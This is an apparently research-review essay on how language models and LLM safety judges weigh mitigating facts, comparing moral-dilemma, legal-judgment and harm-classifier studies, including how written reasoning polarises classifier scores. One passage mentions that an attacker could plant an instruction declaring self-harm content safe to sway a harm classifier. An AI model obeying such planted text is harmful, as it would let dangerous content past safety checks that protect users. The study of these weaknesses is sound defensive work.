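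The method then estimates how often people invoke each value when they discuss a given topic. For each answer, it draws a few values at random from that distribution, weights them, and tells the model to judge the dilemma by those priorities. One answer may stress loyalty and honesty, and the next privacy and comfort. The prompt never includes how people voted.

| Dilemmas | Gap with pooled models | Gap with Dynamic Moral Profiling |
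|---|---|---|
| All 1,618 | 22 points | 8 points |
| Most divided | 31 points | 5 points |
| 300 new dilemmas | 24 points | 11 points |

The last row, from the published version of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026), is the fairest test because the list of values came partly from people's comments on the original 1,618 dilemmas. Randomness alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the gap did not shrink when Russo and colleagues drew profiles from six broad moral categories instead of the 60 values.

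The 5-point gap on divided dilemmas is surprisingly small, because with 32 independent answers per dilemma, even a model whose probabilities exactly matched the human shares would miss by about 7 points by chance. The method is sensitive to a setting that controls how far each topic's mix of values can depart from the overall mix. The best setting gave the 8-point average, and the other four tested gave averages between 12 and 18 points.

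To use this method, an operator would need to run a judge many times per case and have a record of people's reasons. Someone asking for advice normally sees only one reply, so Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single explanation. In 500 comparisons, 100 participants preferred the merged explanation to the standard one 51.6% of the time. They report this as statistically significant, but a split that close to even could easily be chance. Participants rated the merged explanations as reflecting more perspectives, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale.

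### How easily verdicts flip

A middle verdict is less useful if a small change in wording removes it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how rewording affects verdicts, using 2,939 posts from early 2025 and four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Another model edited the posts without changing the underlying conflict, and the four models judged them again with all five labels available.

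Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is no more than the models' own variation when they judged the same text repeatedly. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. Short additions meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", changed 10.8%. The results for all edits together depended heavily on the first verdict:

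| First verdict | Share that changed |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Author at fault | 29.8% |
| Author not at fault | 8.9% |

(One passage of the paper gives 30.2% for "no one at fault".)

In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine has often made her very anxious. Three of the four models first answered "no one at fault". The editor then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models switched to "author at fault". The edit didn't change the facts, but it made him sound less willing to doubt himself.

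A rare label has a higher flip rate than a common one when equal numbers of cases move in each direction, so these flip rates don't prove that models are moving away from middle verdicts. "Author not at fault" was the common label here, at 55.6% of the original verdicts. If 50 of 100 "no one at fault" verdicts became "author not at fault", and 50 of 600 moved the other way, the rates would be 50% and 8%, but neither label would have become less common. On balance, changes in point of view moved verdicts towards shared blame.

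Merging the labels into "blamed" and "not blamed" would have hidden much of this movement. In 42.0% of flips, the label changed but whether the author was blamed did not, as when "author at fault" became "everyone at fault". The share was 72% for GPT-4.1 and 22% for Qwen, which rarely used the middle labels.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, but they used a temperature of 0.4, which makes the model choose its most probable answer more often. At that setting, a model that gave one of two verdicts a probability of 80% would choose it about 97% of the time. Repeated answers can therefore make a model seem more certain than its probabilities suggest.

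The format of the question mattered more than most edits to the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested several formats on a sample that deliberately included many rare verdicts, so only the differences between formats are informative. Models put all the blame on one side in 71.0% of cases when they gave the verdict first and 67.2% when they explained first. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a message that developers use to direct a model, raised the figure to 78.8%. Extended written reasoning hardly made verdicts more stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three formats in 67.8% of cases without it and 69.2% with it.

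When the models were given only the story and were not asked for a label, they mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. The share of replies that blamed the author alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and another model classified 21.0% of replies as giving no verdict. That classifier found "no verdict" more often than human raters did, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, some of the firm blame in these studies seems to come from asking the models for a label.

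### Stronger preferences in the Moral Machine

Earlier comparisons used much starker choices. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2024), Takemoto turned its scenarios into text and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 to choose between two outcomes. GPT-4 judged 10,000 scenarios and the others 50,000. The study measured how much each feature of a group, such as being larger or obeying the law, raised its chance of being spared.

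Most of the models shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards saving fewer people, and Llama 2 was nearly neutral between humans and pets. GPT-4 held both preferences more strongly than people did, as well as a preference for law-abiding pedestrians. Takemoto suggests that training may reward confident predictions. Later work extended the experiment to 52 models and to 107 languages, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*.

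A 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, describes the models' preferences as "almost deterministic". That is stronger than Takemoto's data allow, because an average over many forced choices doesn't reveal how sure a model was in any one of them. Two invented models that must choose between a larger and a smaller group show the difference:

| | Probability of sparing the larger group | Share of choices that spare it |
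|---|---|---|
| Model A, always gives its more probable answer | 0.75 in every case | 100% |
| Model B | 0.99 in half the cases, 0.01 in the rest | 50% |

Model A seems uncompromising despite its moderate probabilities, and Model B seems balanced despite its polarised scores, perhaps because it always spares pedestrians regardless of numbers. The human average is ambiguous in the same way. Takemoto recorded only the choices and left out scenarios in which a model declined to choose (about 5% for the GPT models and 20% for Llama 2). Some of those refusals may have been as close to a middle verdict as the format allowed. The repeated questioning in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* is better evidence of polarised scores because it measures the spread of answers within each dilemma.

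### Limits of forum data and forced choices

Reddit users tend to be young, male, educated and liberal, and the posts contain only the poster's side of the story. A model whose verdicts differ from the forum's may still match those of another group of people. Raters in safety datasets also differ from one another.

The votes on a post are also not fully independent, because commenters can read earlier verdicts before voting. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of seeing others' votes in an experiment with 2,159 people. Participants judged a dilemma, saw how the forum's votes had split, and judged it again. In 15.9% of cases they changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw no votes. Others became more confident after seeing the votes.

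Chen and colleagues also measured how sure people were separately from how much they disagreed. For each of 135 dilemmas, they recorded how evenly the verdicts split and what share of the comments on each side sounded certain. When the verdicts split almost evenly, either side could be the more certain one, so it isn't possible to tell how sure people were from the verdicts alone.

Forced choices also introduce distortions. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that language models tend to answer "no" more often than "yes" in moral dilemmas, so the effect of a question's wording can look like a moral preference. This problem may affect much of the field. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and argue that existing evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios.

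The forum, like the safety datasets, rarely contains two cases that differ only in an excuse. The edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study changed how the story was told rather than what happened.

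## Experiments that change a mitigating fact or a rule

Some experiments change one mitigating fact in a case and keep the rest fixed, while others keep the case and rewrite the policy. Much of the work on changed facts comes from law, where scholars have long argued about how far fairness should soften a rule. Computer scientists have rewritten policies for safety judges.

### Safety judges under a new policy

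Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested ten general language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three harm classifiers. Each had to label prompts as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The study uses two measures:

context-sensitivity = cases whose verdict changes when the prompt includes extra information ÷ all cases

steerability = cases whose verdict changes when the policy changes ÷ all cases

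A judge could score high on either measure by switching from right answers to wrong ones, so Alloula and colleagues also checked the verdicts against human labels.

The standard policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It generally classified neutral information as safe and more serious content as unsafe. Annotators had recorded each prompt's subject and severity separately, so the researchers could work out the correct label under two other policies they wrote. One classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services.

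On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, over 15% of verdicts should have changed under the new policies. The judges changed about 5% on average. Even if all those changes were correct, at least one prompt in ten kept a verdict that was wrong under the new policy.

Removing the standard policy changed the judges' accuracy by no more than about 0.02. A developer who tests a judge only on a conventional policy therefore can't tell whether the judge is relying on the policy's text or on habits from training.

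The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it had nothing to do with safety. Under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, most of them labelled every text about sports and school subjects correctly. Some did worse on texts that were harmful in the ordinary sense, which this policy counted as safe. The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya mislabelled between 15% and 45% of those texts.

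Alloula and colleagues then kept the categories and definitions but removed every mention of safety, and asked the judges to sort prompts into classes 1 and 2. The judges responded more than twice as much to the new policies, though still less than the policies required. Because the labels and the safety vocabulary changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Alloula and colleagues propose a Bayesian explanation, in which training supplies a prior belief and the policy supplies evidence. Suppose training has left a judge with odds of 99 to 1 that a message about self-harm is "unsafe", and a policy declaring such messages safe shifts the odds by a factor of ten. The odds are now 9.9 to 1, so the judge still answers "unsafe", with a probability of 0.91. If the labels are 1 and 2 instead, training favours neither, and the same factor of ten moves the judge from even odds to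 a probability of 0.91 for the label that the policy requires. If this account is right, judges with polarised scores will also be hard to steer.

Some of the resistance may be deliberate, since an attacker could write an instruction declaring self-harm content safe, and a developer might want a harm classifier to ignore it. But the same resistance is a fault for an operator with an unusual but legitimate policy. Judges that adapted to one new policy tended to adapt to the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65), but they weren't consistently more or less accurate than the rest, so benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal this fault.

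The experiments on added context are only indirectly relevant to mitigation, because the context never changed the correct label. It explained regional terms, such as the French slang "les meufs", or words and events that had appeared after July 2024. The explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06 on 194 English prompts built around the newer material. They did not consistently help on the multilingual prompts, probably because most judges already knew the terms.

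Judges changed their verdicts less often when a prompt's words were common in training text. Explaining a familiar insult might therefore have less effect than defining a new word, but the study didn't test this. Alloula and colleagues cite an experiment closer to the question, in which harm classifiers missed many dangerous requests when the danger depended on a description of the user. That experiment added facts that made requests worse, rather than mitigating facts.

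### Sympathy and precedent in a war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal modelled on a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It had four versions. Each combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant with a lower court decision that either agreed or conflicted with precedent, the earlier rulings on the same legal question.

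Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran, in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that Claude drafted and they edited, describe their attempts to change this. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it explicitly to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This suggests that it had registered the facts and given them no weight. The explanation may not reflect how it reached the decision, however. Posner made that point about AI judges in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

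The study had only 31 human judges, with 15 or 16 at each level of sympathy. If about half of the judges in each group upheld the conviction, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The study can support the claim that sympathy has a large effect on human judges, but not a precise estimate of that effect.

A follow-up paper on the same appeal, also called *Judge AI* (2026), describes GPT-4o as an older model. It similarly concludes that language models in general handle the case competently but decide it more like students than like professional judges.

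### A rule with a correct answer

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a more technical question. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a driver gives a friend a lift and injures the friend in an accident, and the court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court's own state used a fixed rule or a flexible standard to choose between the two laws.

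GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in 100% of cases, and the judges did so in 52%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, since there were only two possible answers.

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a flexible standard gives judges some discretion, so a departure from it may be legitimate. If discretion explained most of the errors, judges should have made far fewer under the fixed rule. They followed the rule more often than the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

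GPT-5's perfect score is poor evidence that it handles mixed cases badly. Near-certainty is appropriate when a question has a correct answer and the model can identify it. The score would count against GPT-5 only if the sympathetic facts should have changed the answer.

### Told to follow the law, or told to be fair

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases in which a legal rule conflicts with a fair outcome. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, while people balanced law and justice.

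An invented claim illustrates the difference. Suppose the law supports it completely (1) and fairness supports it weakly (0.2), and a judge combines them:

support for the claim = w × law + (1 − w) × fairness

A person who gives both kinds of consideration equal weight (w = 0.5) arrives at 0.6. The models behave as if w were close to 1 under one instruction and close to 0 under the other, so their result is near 1 or near 0.2. They can evidently use either kind, but they rarely use both in the same decision.

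Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. But Katz and Zamir found that prompting them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid. Similar prompts had failed on GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal, so a prompt's effect may depend on the case. Training models to make exceptions to rules is another possible remedy.

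These models switched almost completely when the instructions changed, whereas the safety judges barely changed. This may be because safety training teaches a model which texts to call unsafe, while no comparable training teaches it to favor law over fairness. The judges' success with the ball-sports policy fits that explanation, but the studies used different models and tasks.

Questions that allow only two answers can't explain all of this rigidity. *AI and the Law*, Katz's research page at Bar-Ilan University, describes experiments in which one party to a contract faces genuine hardship. People sometimes waived their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, although that option was available, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

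Models can also be rigid in opposite directions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports a study of 158,388 decisions by five AI systems. The systems decided whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if compensation would leave the other party no worse off. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time, so replacing one model with the other would reverse nearly all the advice.

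### The three-step test of guilt

Self-defence and similar excuses allow a stricter test than sympathy does, because the law itself makes them count. Courts in Germany, Japan, China and some other countries decide guilt in three steps and acquit if any step fails. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, used these steps to turn convictions into acquittals:

| Step | Question | Example of a change that leads to acquittal |
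|---|---|---|
| Offence | Does the conduct meet the definition of the crime? | A logger fells 3 cubic metres of timber, when the crime requires at least 10 |
| Justification | Did the defendant have a lawful reason? | The defendant injured someone in self-defence |
| Culpability | Can the court hold the defendant responsible? | The defendant was below the age of criminal responsibility |

Chinese datasets for predicting criminal charges contained only convictions. Zhang and colleagues built a new dataset, LJPIV, by having a language model rewrite half of the cases in three existing datasets so that one of the steps failed. Five legal annotators checked samples and corrected errors over five rounds.

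The instructions in *PROSE* (2026), a later study of bias toward guilty verdicts, show why such edits need care. An attack on the defendant must come before or during the defendant's own act, because a later event can't justify a completed offence. If a defendant didn't know that goods were stolen, the case fails at the first step, not the third.

DISC-LawLLM, the best of three models trained on legal texts, named the right charge in 61% of the guilty cases but acquitted none of the innocent defendants. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training on guilty verdicts alone. Harm datasets that drop or merge their middle labels could have a similar effect.

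Two general models did better once they had to consider innocence. The table gives their accuracy on 560 test cases, half of them guilty:

| Method | Qwen2-7B | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the charge | 29.8% | 24.5% |
| Ask, with a reminder to consider innocence | 35.2% | 27.7% |
| Ask about the three steps separately | 50.7% | 46.3% |
| Train on the new cases, one question | 82.7% | 82.3% |
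| Train on the new cases, three questions | 87.0% | 87.3% |

In guilty cases, a model had to pick the right charge out of 112 to be correct, so a bias toward guilt isn't the only reason for the low figures. The trained models also lost much of their advantage on cases from other sources. Qwen2's accuracy with three questions fell from 87% to 68% on one of the two other datasets and to 56% on the second, which had only 80 cases.

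Acquittals based on culpability and acquittals based on justification each make up a tenth of the test cases. Removing the separate question about culpability from the trained Qwen2 model lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points, and removing the justification question as well lowered it by another 8.6. The model therefore seems to have missed nearly all of these acquittals unless it was asked about the specific excuse. A developer who wants a harm judge to consider provocation may need to ask it about provocation directly.

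However, under this method, the verdict is "not guilty" whenever the model answers "yes" to the question about justification or the one about culpability, no matter how strong the evidence is on the other steps. The separate questions help a model notice an excuse, but the method doesn't require it to decide how much the excuse should count.

### Adding a defence lawyer

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, suspected that models trained on rewritten cases learn artificial signs of innocence. To check, they collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean criminal courts. They argue that written judgments largely describe the facts from the prosecution's point of view, so a model reads an account slanted towards guilt even when the court acquitted.

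The model trained on LJPIV wrongly convicted 9% of innocent defendants in rewritten cases from the same source as its training data, 48% in rewritten cases from another source, and 83% in real Korean cases. Jeong and Lee interpret this as overfitting to artificial cues, but the Korean cases also came from a different legal system. The model cleared 50% of the guilty defendants in the Korean cases, so it convicted innocent people more often than guilty ones. It therefore seems to judge unfamiliar cases poorly in general, as well as being biased toward guilt.

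Their own method, OBJECTION, needs no training. One language model plays both judge and defence lawyer. At each of the three steps, the judge gives a provisional verdict, the lawyer argues for reasonable doubt, and the judge decides again with that argument in the prompt. The process stops as soon as a step fails. For the offence step, the model first sorts the facts into the offender, the victim or target, the act and the state of mind, which gives the lawyer specific points to challenge.

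With Qwen-2.5-7B, wrongful convictions in the Korean cases fell to 17%. Comparing that with the 83% for the LJPIV model overstates what the lawyer contributed, because the two systems differ in other ways. A closer comparison is with the same model using the three steps and the sorted facts but no lawyer:

| Model | Innocent defendants convicted, without → with OBJECTION | Guilty defendants acquitted, without → with OBJECTION |
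|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 17% | 10% → 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% → 30% | 1% → 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% → 46% | 45% → 19% |

OBJECTION prevented many wrongful convictions by Qwen and Gemma and caused a smaller number of wrongful acquittals. It had the opposite effect on Llama, which convicted more innocent people. The average of the two error rates fell for all three models (from 47% to 24% for Qwen), so the method did more than make them lenient. The gains were smaller for two commercial models. Wrongful convictions fell from 77% to 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 60% to 58% with GPT-4.1-mini.

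On one set of rewritten Chinese cases, Qwen convicted 23% of innocent defendants and acquitted 22% of guilty ones when it used the full method, which includes a lawyer. With only the lawyer removed, it convicted 39% of innocent defendants and acquitted 2% of guilty ones. The average error was about the same, so the lawyer mainly replaced wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the decision boundary. They defend the tradeoff by arguing that a court can correct a wrongful acquittal but not a wrongful conviction.

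The exchange can also be extreme. When Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to the model trained on LJPIV, the share of guilty defendants it acquitted rose from 2.4% to 99.6%. With a gentler lawyer prompt, Qwen gave intermediate results, convicting 59% of innocent defendants in the Korean cases. An operator can therefore adjust how often the system convicts, much as with a threshold, but each defendant is still either convicted or acquitted.

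### When ignoring sympathy is correct

If a court should ignore sympathy where the law makes it irrelevant, then GPT-4o handled the war-crimes appeal properly and the federal judges made the mistake. A Washington Post column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* allows for both this reading and the opposite one, and suggests that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be the same thing.

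Posner and Saran also leave open whether following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better or worse judge. They have doubts because GPT-4o decided like students, who aren't qualified to be judges. This argument is weak by itself, because students may lack experience and still be right to set sympathy aside.

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) takes real judgments, changes one fact at a time, and submits each version in a separate query so that the model can't compare them. Its method includes a neutral standard, under which irrelevant changes should not affect the result. A model that failed to respond to sympathy would pass this test.

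The objection is convincing for the sympathy experiments, because they show that GPT-4o differs from federal judges but not that it fails to weigh something it should. It is weaker against Katz and Zamir's results, because human professionals took both law and justice into account. A defender of the models could still reply that they were following their instructions. The objection fails against the LJPIV results, since the law requires a court to consider self-defence and age. DISC-LawLLM's failure to acquit anyone was therefore a legal error.

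Which facts are relevant to a harm judge depends on the platform's policy, so a tester has to specify the policy before treating an unchanged verdict as a failure. The results from Alloula and colleagues suggest that a judge may still apply the boundary it learned in training even when it receives a written exemption for replies to a harasser.

### What a two-way ruling can reveal

Two-way rulings can reveal whether a fact changes the decision, and in which direction. They are a poor guide to how much weight the fact received. Suppose three invented judges rule on the insulting reply with and without its history:

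| Judge | Probability of "block" without the history | Probability of "block" with it | More probable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.55 | "block" both times |
| B | 0.52 | 0.48 | changes to "allow" |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | "block" both times |

The provocation moves Judge A ten times as far as it moves Judge B, but only Judge B changes its verdict. If each judge always gives its more probable answer, A looks the same as C. Alloula and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of zero, which has nearly this effect, so the 5% figure counts only the cases that crossed the boundary. Other cases may have moved towards the boundary without crossing it. Drawing many answers at a temperature of one would distinguish A from C, because A's share of "block" verdicts would fall from about 95% to 55%.

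Comparisons between a model and a group of people have a related weakness. If each federal judge applied a fixed personal cutoff and always ruled the same way on the same file, sympathetic facts would push only some judges past their cutoffs. The group's share of convictions would then change gradually even though every judge was rigid. A single model asked repeatedly does not have this mix of cutoffs. Katz and Zamir's finding that models' decisions vary far less than people's could partly reflect this difference. The difference would still matter to a platform that replaced a varied team of moderators with one model.

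The legal verdicts also leave out most mitigation in the ordinary sense. Successful self-defence removes guilt entirely, so "not guilty" is the correct answer and not an extreme one. By contrast, *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written Chinese judgments, lists circumstances such as voluntary surrender, confession, remorse and compensation for the victim, which support a lighter sentence for someone who is still guilty. A model could weigh all of these correctly without changing any guilty verdict. Jeong and Lee leave sentencing to future work.

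Graded outputs offer some evidence against the picture of a model that can't be moved. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors and give severity scores after a defendant's statement. It then fitted a linear model to the scores:

severity = constant + b1 × emotion + b2 × remorse + b3 × background fit

Each factor is measured in standard deviations, so b2 is the change in severity associated with a one standard deviation increase in remorse. Background fit measures how well the defendant's background matches the juror's ideology. The simulated jurors responded to emotion, remorse and background in ways that resemble findings on human juries, but sometimes they became distrustful instead. Responding to remorse may be proper weighing, but responding to ideological fit is bias, so a change in severity doesn't by itself show good judgment.

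*LLMs on Trial* distinguishes a difference in how a model treats two groups from a difference in how accurate it is for each. Sentence lengths can reveal the first even without the second. If the correct sentence is 24 months, a model that gives women 22 months and men 26 is off by two months for both, but it still treats them differently. Guilty verdicts alone would not show this difference.

A graded judgement can also lead to a one-sided action. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) measures the two separately, using stories about two patients who need the same scarce treatment. One has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or similar behaviour that may have contributed to the illness. Respondents rate how responsible that patient is for the behaviour, for the illness and for going without treatment. They also choose which patient should receive the treatment, with a random draw as a third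 option. A respondent could rate the patient as only partly responsible and still refuse them the treatment every time. Moderation systems could likewise record a severity rating for the insulting reply alongside the decision to block it.

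## Experiments on written reasoning and confidence

Some developers have a harm classifier or LLM judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the harassment case this could help, because a model that has to discuss the case may mention the months of provocation it would miss in a quick verdict. But written reasoning usually ends in a conclusion. A model that has just written that the reply is abusive and should be blocked is unlikely to give "warn" much probability in the next line.

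### The same models with reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on spotting unsafe text and on spotting answers that the supplied documents don't support. Each model judged every text twice, once directly and once after writing its reasoning. Some models reason by default, so the researchers gave them an empty reasoning section to make them answer directly.

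To get a score, they supplied the answer up to the point where the label begins and read the probability of each possible next word:

score = P("unsafe") ÷ (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60 and "safe" has 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. In the reasoning condition, the researchers measured these probabilities after the model had finished reasoning. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same formula for yes-or-no verdicts and warns that a single sampled verdict discards most of the information about how cases rank.

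The table gives averages over nine safety test sets. Only the first model had further training as a harm classifier.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% → 65.8% | 21.7% → 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% → 78.9% | 33.5% → 21.7% |
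| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% → 81.9% | 32.6% → 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% |

Recall fell for every model, while accuracy rose less consistently. Two models lost accuracy, and only the smallest gained more than four points. The loss of recall also depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept. At a 5% false-positive rate, the fine-tuned model's recall fell from 62.6% to 46.0%, a much smaller drop than at 1%.

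With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when they were wrong. Without it, more of the scores were between 0.3 and 0.7. To trace the change, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each word and read the score at that point. In one example, the Llama-3-8B model without fine-tuning gave a safe prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end.

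The average score also rose during reasoning across the false alarms of several models. This is limited evidence, because a false alarm is by definition a safe text whose score ended above 0.5, so the selection favours scores that went up. Reasoning also cleared 705 of the 1,095 safe texts that the same Llama-3-8B model had wrongly flagged when it answered directly, and it caused 63 new false alarms. The model's overall accuracy still fell, so it probably missed more unsafe texts when it reasoned.

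### Why recall falls

Since recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, reasoning must have made the order worse.

With reasoning, the fine-tuned model flagged 153 of every 1,000 safe texts at a threshold of 0.5. A 1% false alarm rate allows only ten, so the operator has to raise the threshold until the other 143 fall below it. If most of them score around 0.99, as the unsafe texts do, the model will miss those too. With reasoning, its recall at the 1% rate was zero on two of the nine test sets. One of these was XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, and there the model had a recall of 78.2% without reasoning.

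Reasoning improved the ranking when it removed nearly all the false positives. With reasoning, QwQ-32B wrongly rejected only 2.4% of the well-supported answers in CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 26.6% to 70.6%.

Chegini and colleagues also averaged the two scores with equal weights, which raised recall on CovidQA further, to 79.2%. The benefit was smaller on the safety tests. For the five models whose averaged safety results they tabulate, accuracy was at most one point below that of the better mode, and recall stayed within about three points of its level without reasoning.

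If the score after reasoning is almost exactly 0 or 1, averaging it with the direct score puts every text judged harmful after reasoning in the upper half of the scale and every other text in the lower half. Averaging works because the direct score then sorts the texts within each half. But a text with a direct score of 0.5 ends up near 0.25 or 0.75, so the average helps an operator rank cases without giving mixed cases a middle score.

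Asking the model to state its confidence worked poorly. When QwQ-32B gave a number from 0 to 100, recall at the 1% rate was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Using the probabilities of the label words under the same prompt, recall was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Stated confidence has few distinct values, so many texts get the same score and the operator can't set the threshold precisely.

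A stricter instruction helped more. With reasoning on, telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, from 21.5% to 40.1%. Answering without reasoning still gave better recall overall.

All of these tests treat each text as either safe or unsafe. They show that reasoning can make a model almost certain of a wrong answer, but they don't show what score a text should get when raters disagree about it.

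### Classifiers trained without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on examples that included reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage when it had to answer directly. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, avoided this problem by training separate models on the same 127,465 conversations, with the reasoning either included or removed. Llama-3.2-1B scored an F1 of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. The older T5 model scored 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without it, but Na treats that result as secondary because T5 may be particularly weak at writing out verdicts.

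Na's main model, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters and writes no text. Its recall was 44.8% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning classifier. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because LeanGuard also has a different architecture and newer initial training.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, extended the question to classifiers that handle images as well as text. The reasoning classifier, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, gave 99.8% of its scores as 0 or 1, which left an operator almost no room to set a threshold. Rounding may exaggerate this clustering. If software stores both 0.9991 and 0.9999 as 1, no threshold can separate them, though a threshold on the unrounded scores might.

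The alternative, ResponseGuard, computes a score in one step without writing anything. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, and adjusting a single number after training (temperature scaling) reduced this to 1.5%. Setting aside the least confident half of its verdicts reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. But Na measured calibration against one correct label per case, so the result can't show whether the scores match the spread of human opinion.

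ResponseGuard was slightly better than the reasoning classifier at judging chatbot replies (an average F1 of 77.31 against 76.56) and worse at judging users' requests (75.91 against 78.71). Most of the gap on requests came from images. On text, the reasoning classifier's clearest advantages were on requests with ambiguous intent, which are often mixed cases. Na suggests running the fast classifier on everything and sending uncertain cases to a reasoning model or a person. But if the reasoning model's scores are polarised, the operator will get near-certain verdicts on the cases that the fast classifier scored as uncertain.

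The study covers one reasoning classifier and one family of benchmarks. The two systems also differ in their underlying model and training objective, which could contribute to the polarisation. Na acknowledges that this is not a controlled test of reasoning.

### What the verdict's probability leaves out

A score read after the reasoning answers a narrower question than it seems to. Write x for the case, r for one piece of reasoning and y for the verdict. The label's probability is then P(y | x, r), which takes that reasoning as given. The model's overall probability averages over all the reasoning it could have written:

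P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Suppose a model judging the vicious reply would argue for "block" 60% of the time and for "allow" 40% of the time. After either argument, it gives the matching verdict a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "block" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But in any single run the probability is either 0.99 or 0.01, because the model is uncertain about which argument to write, and it has already written one by the time it reaches the label.

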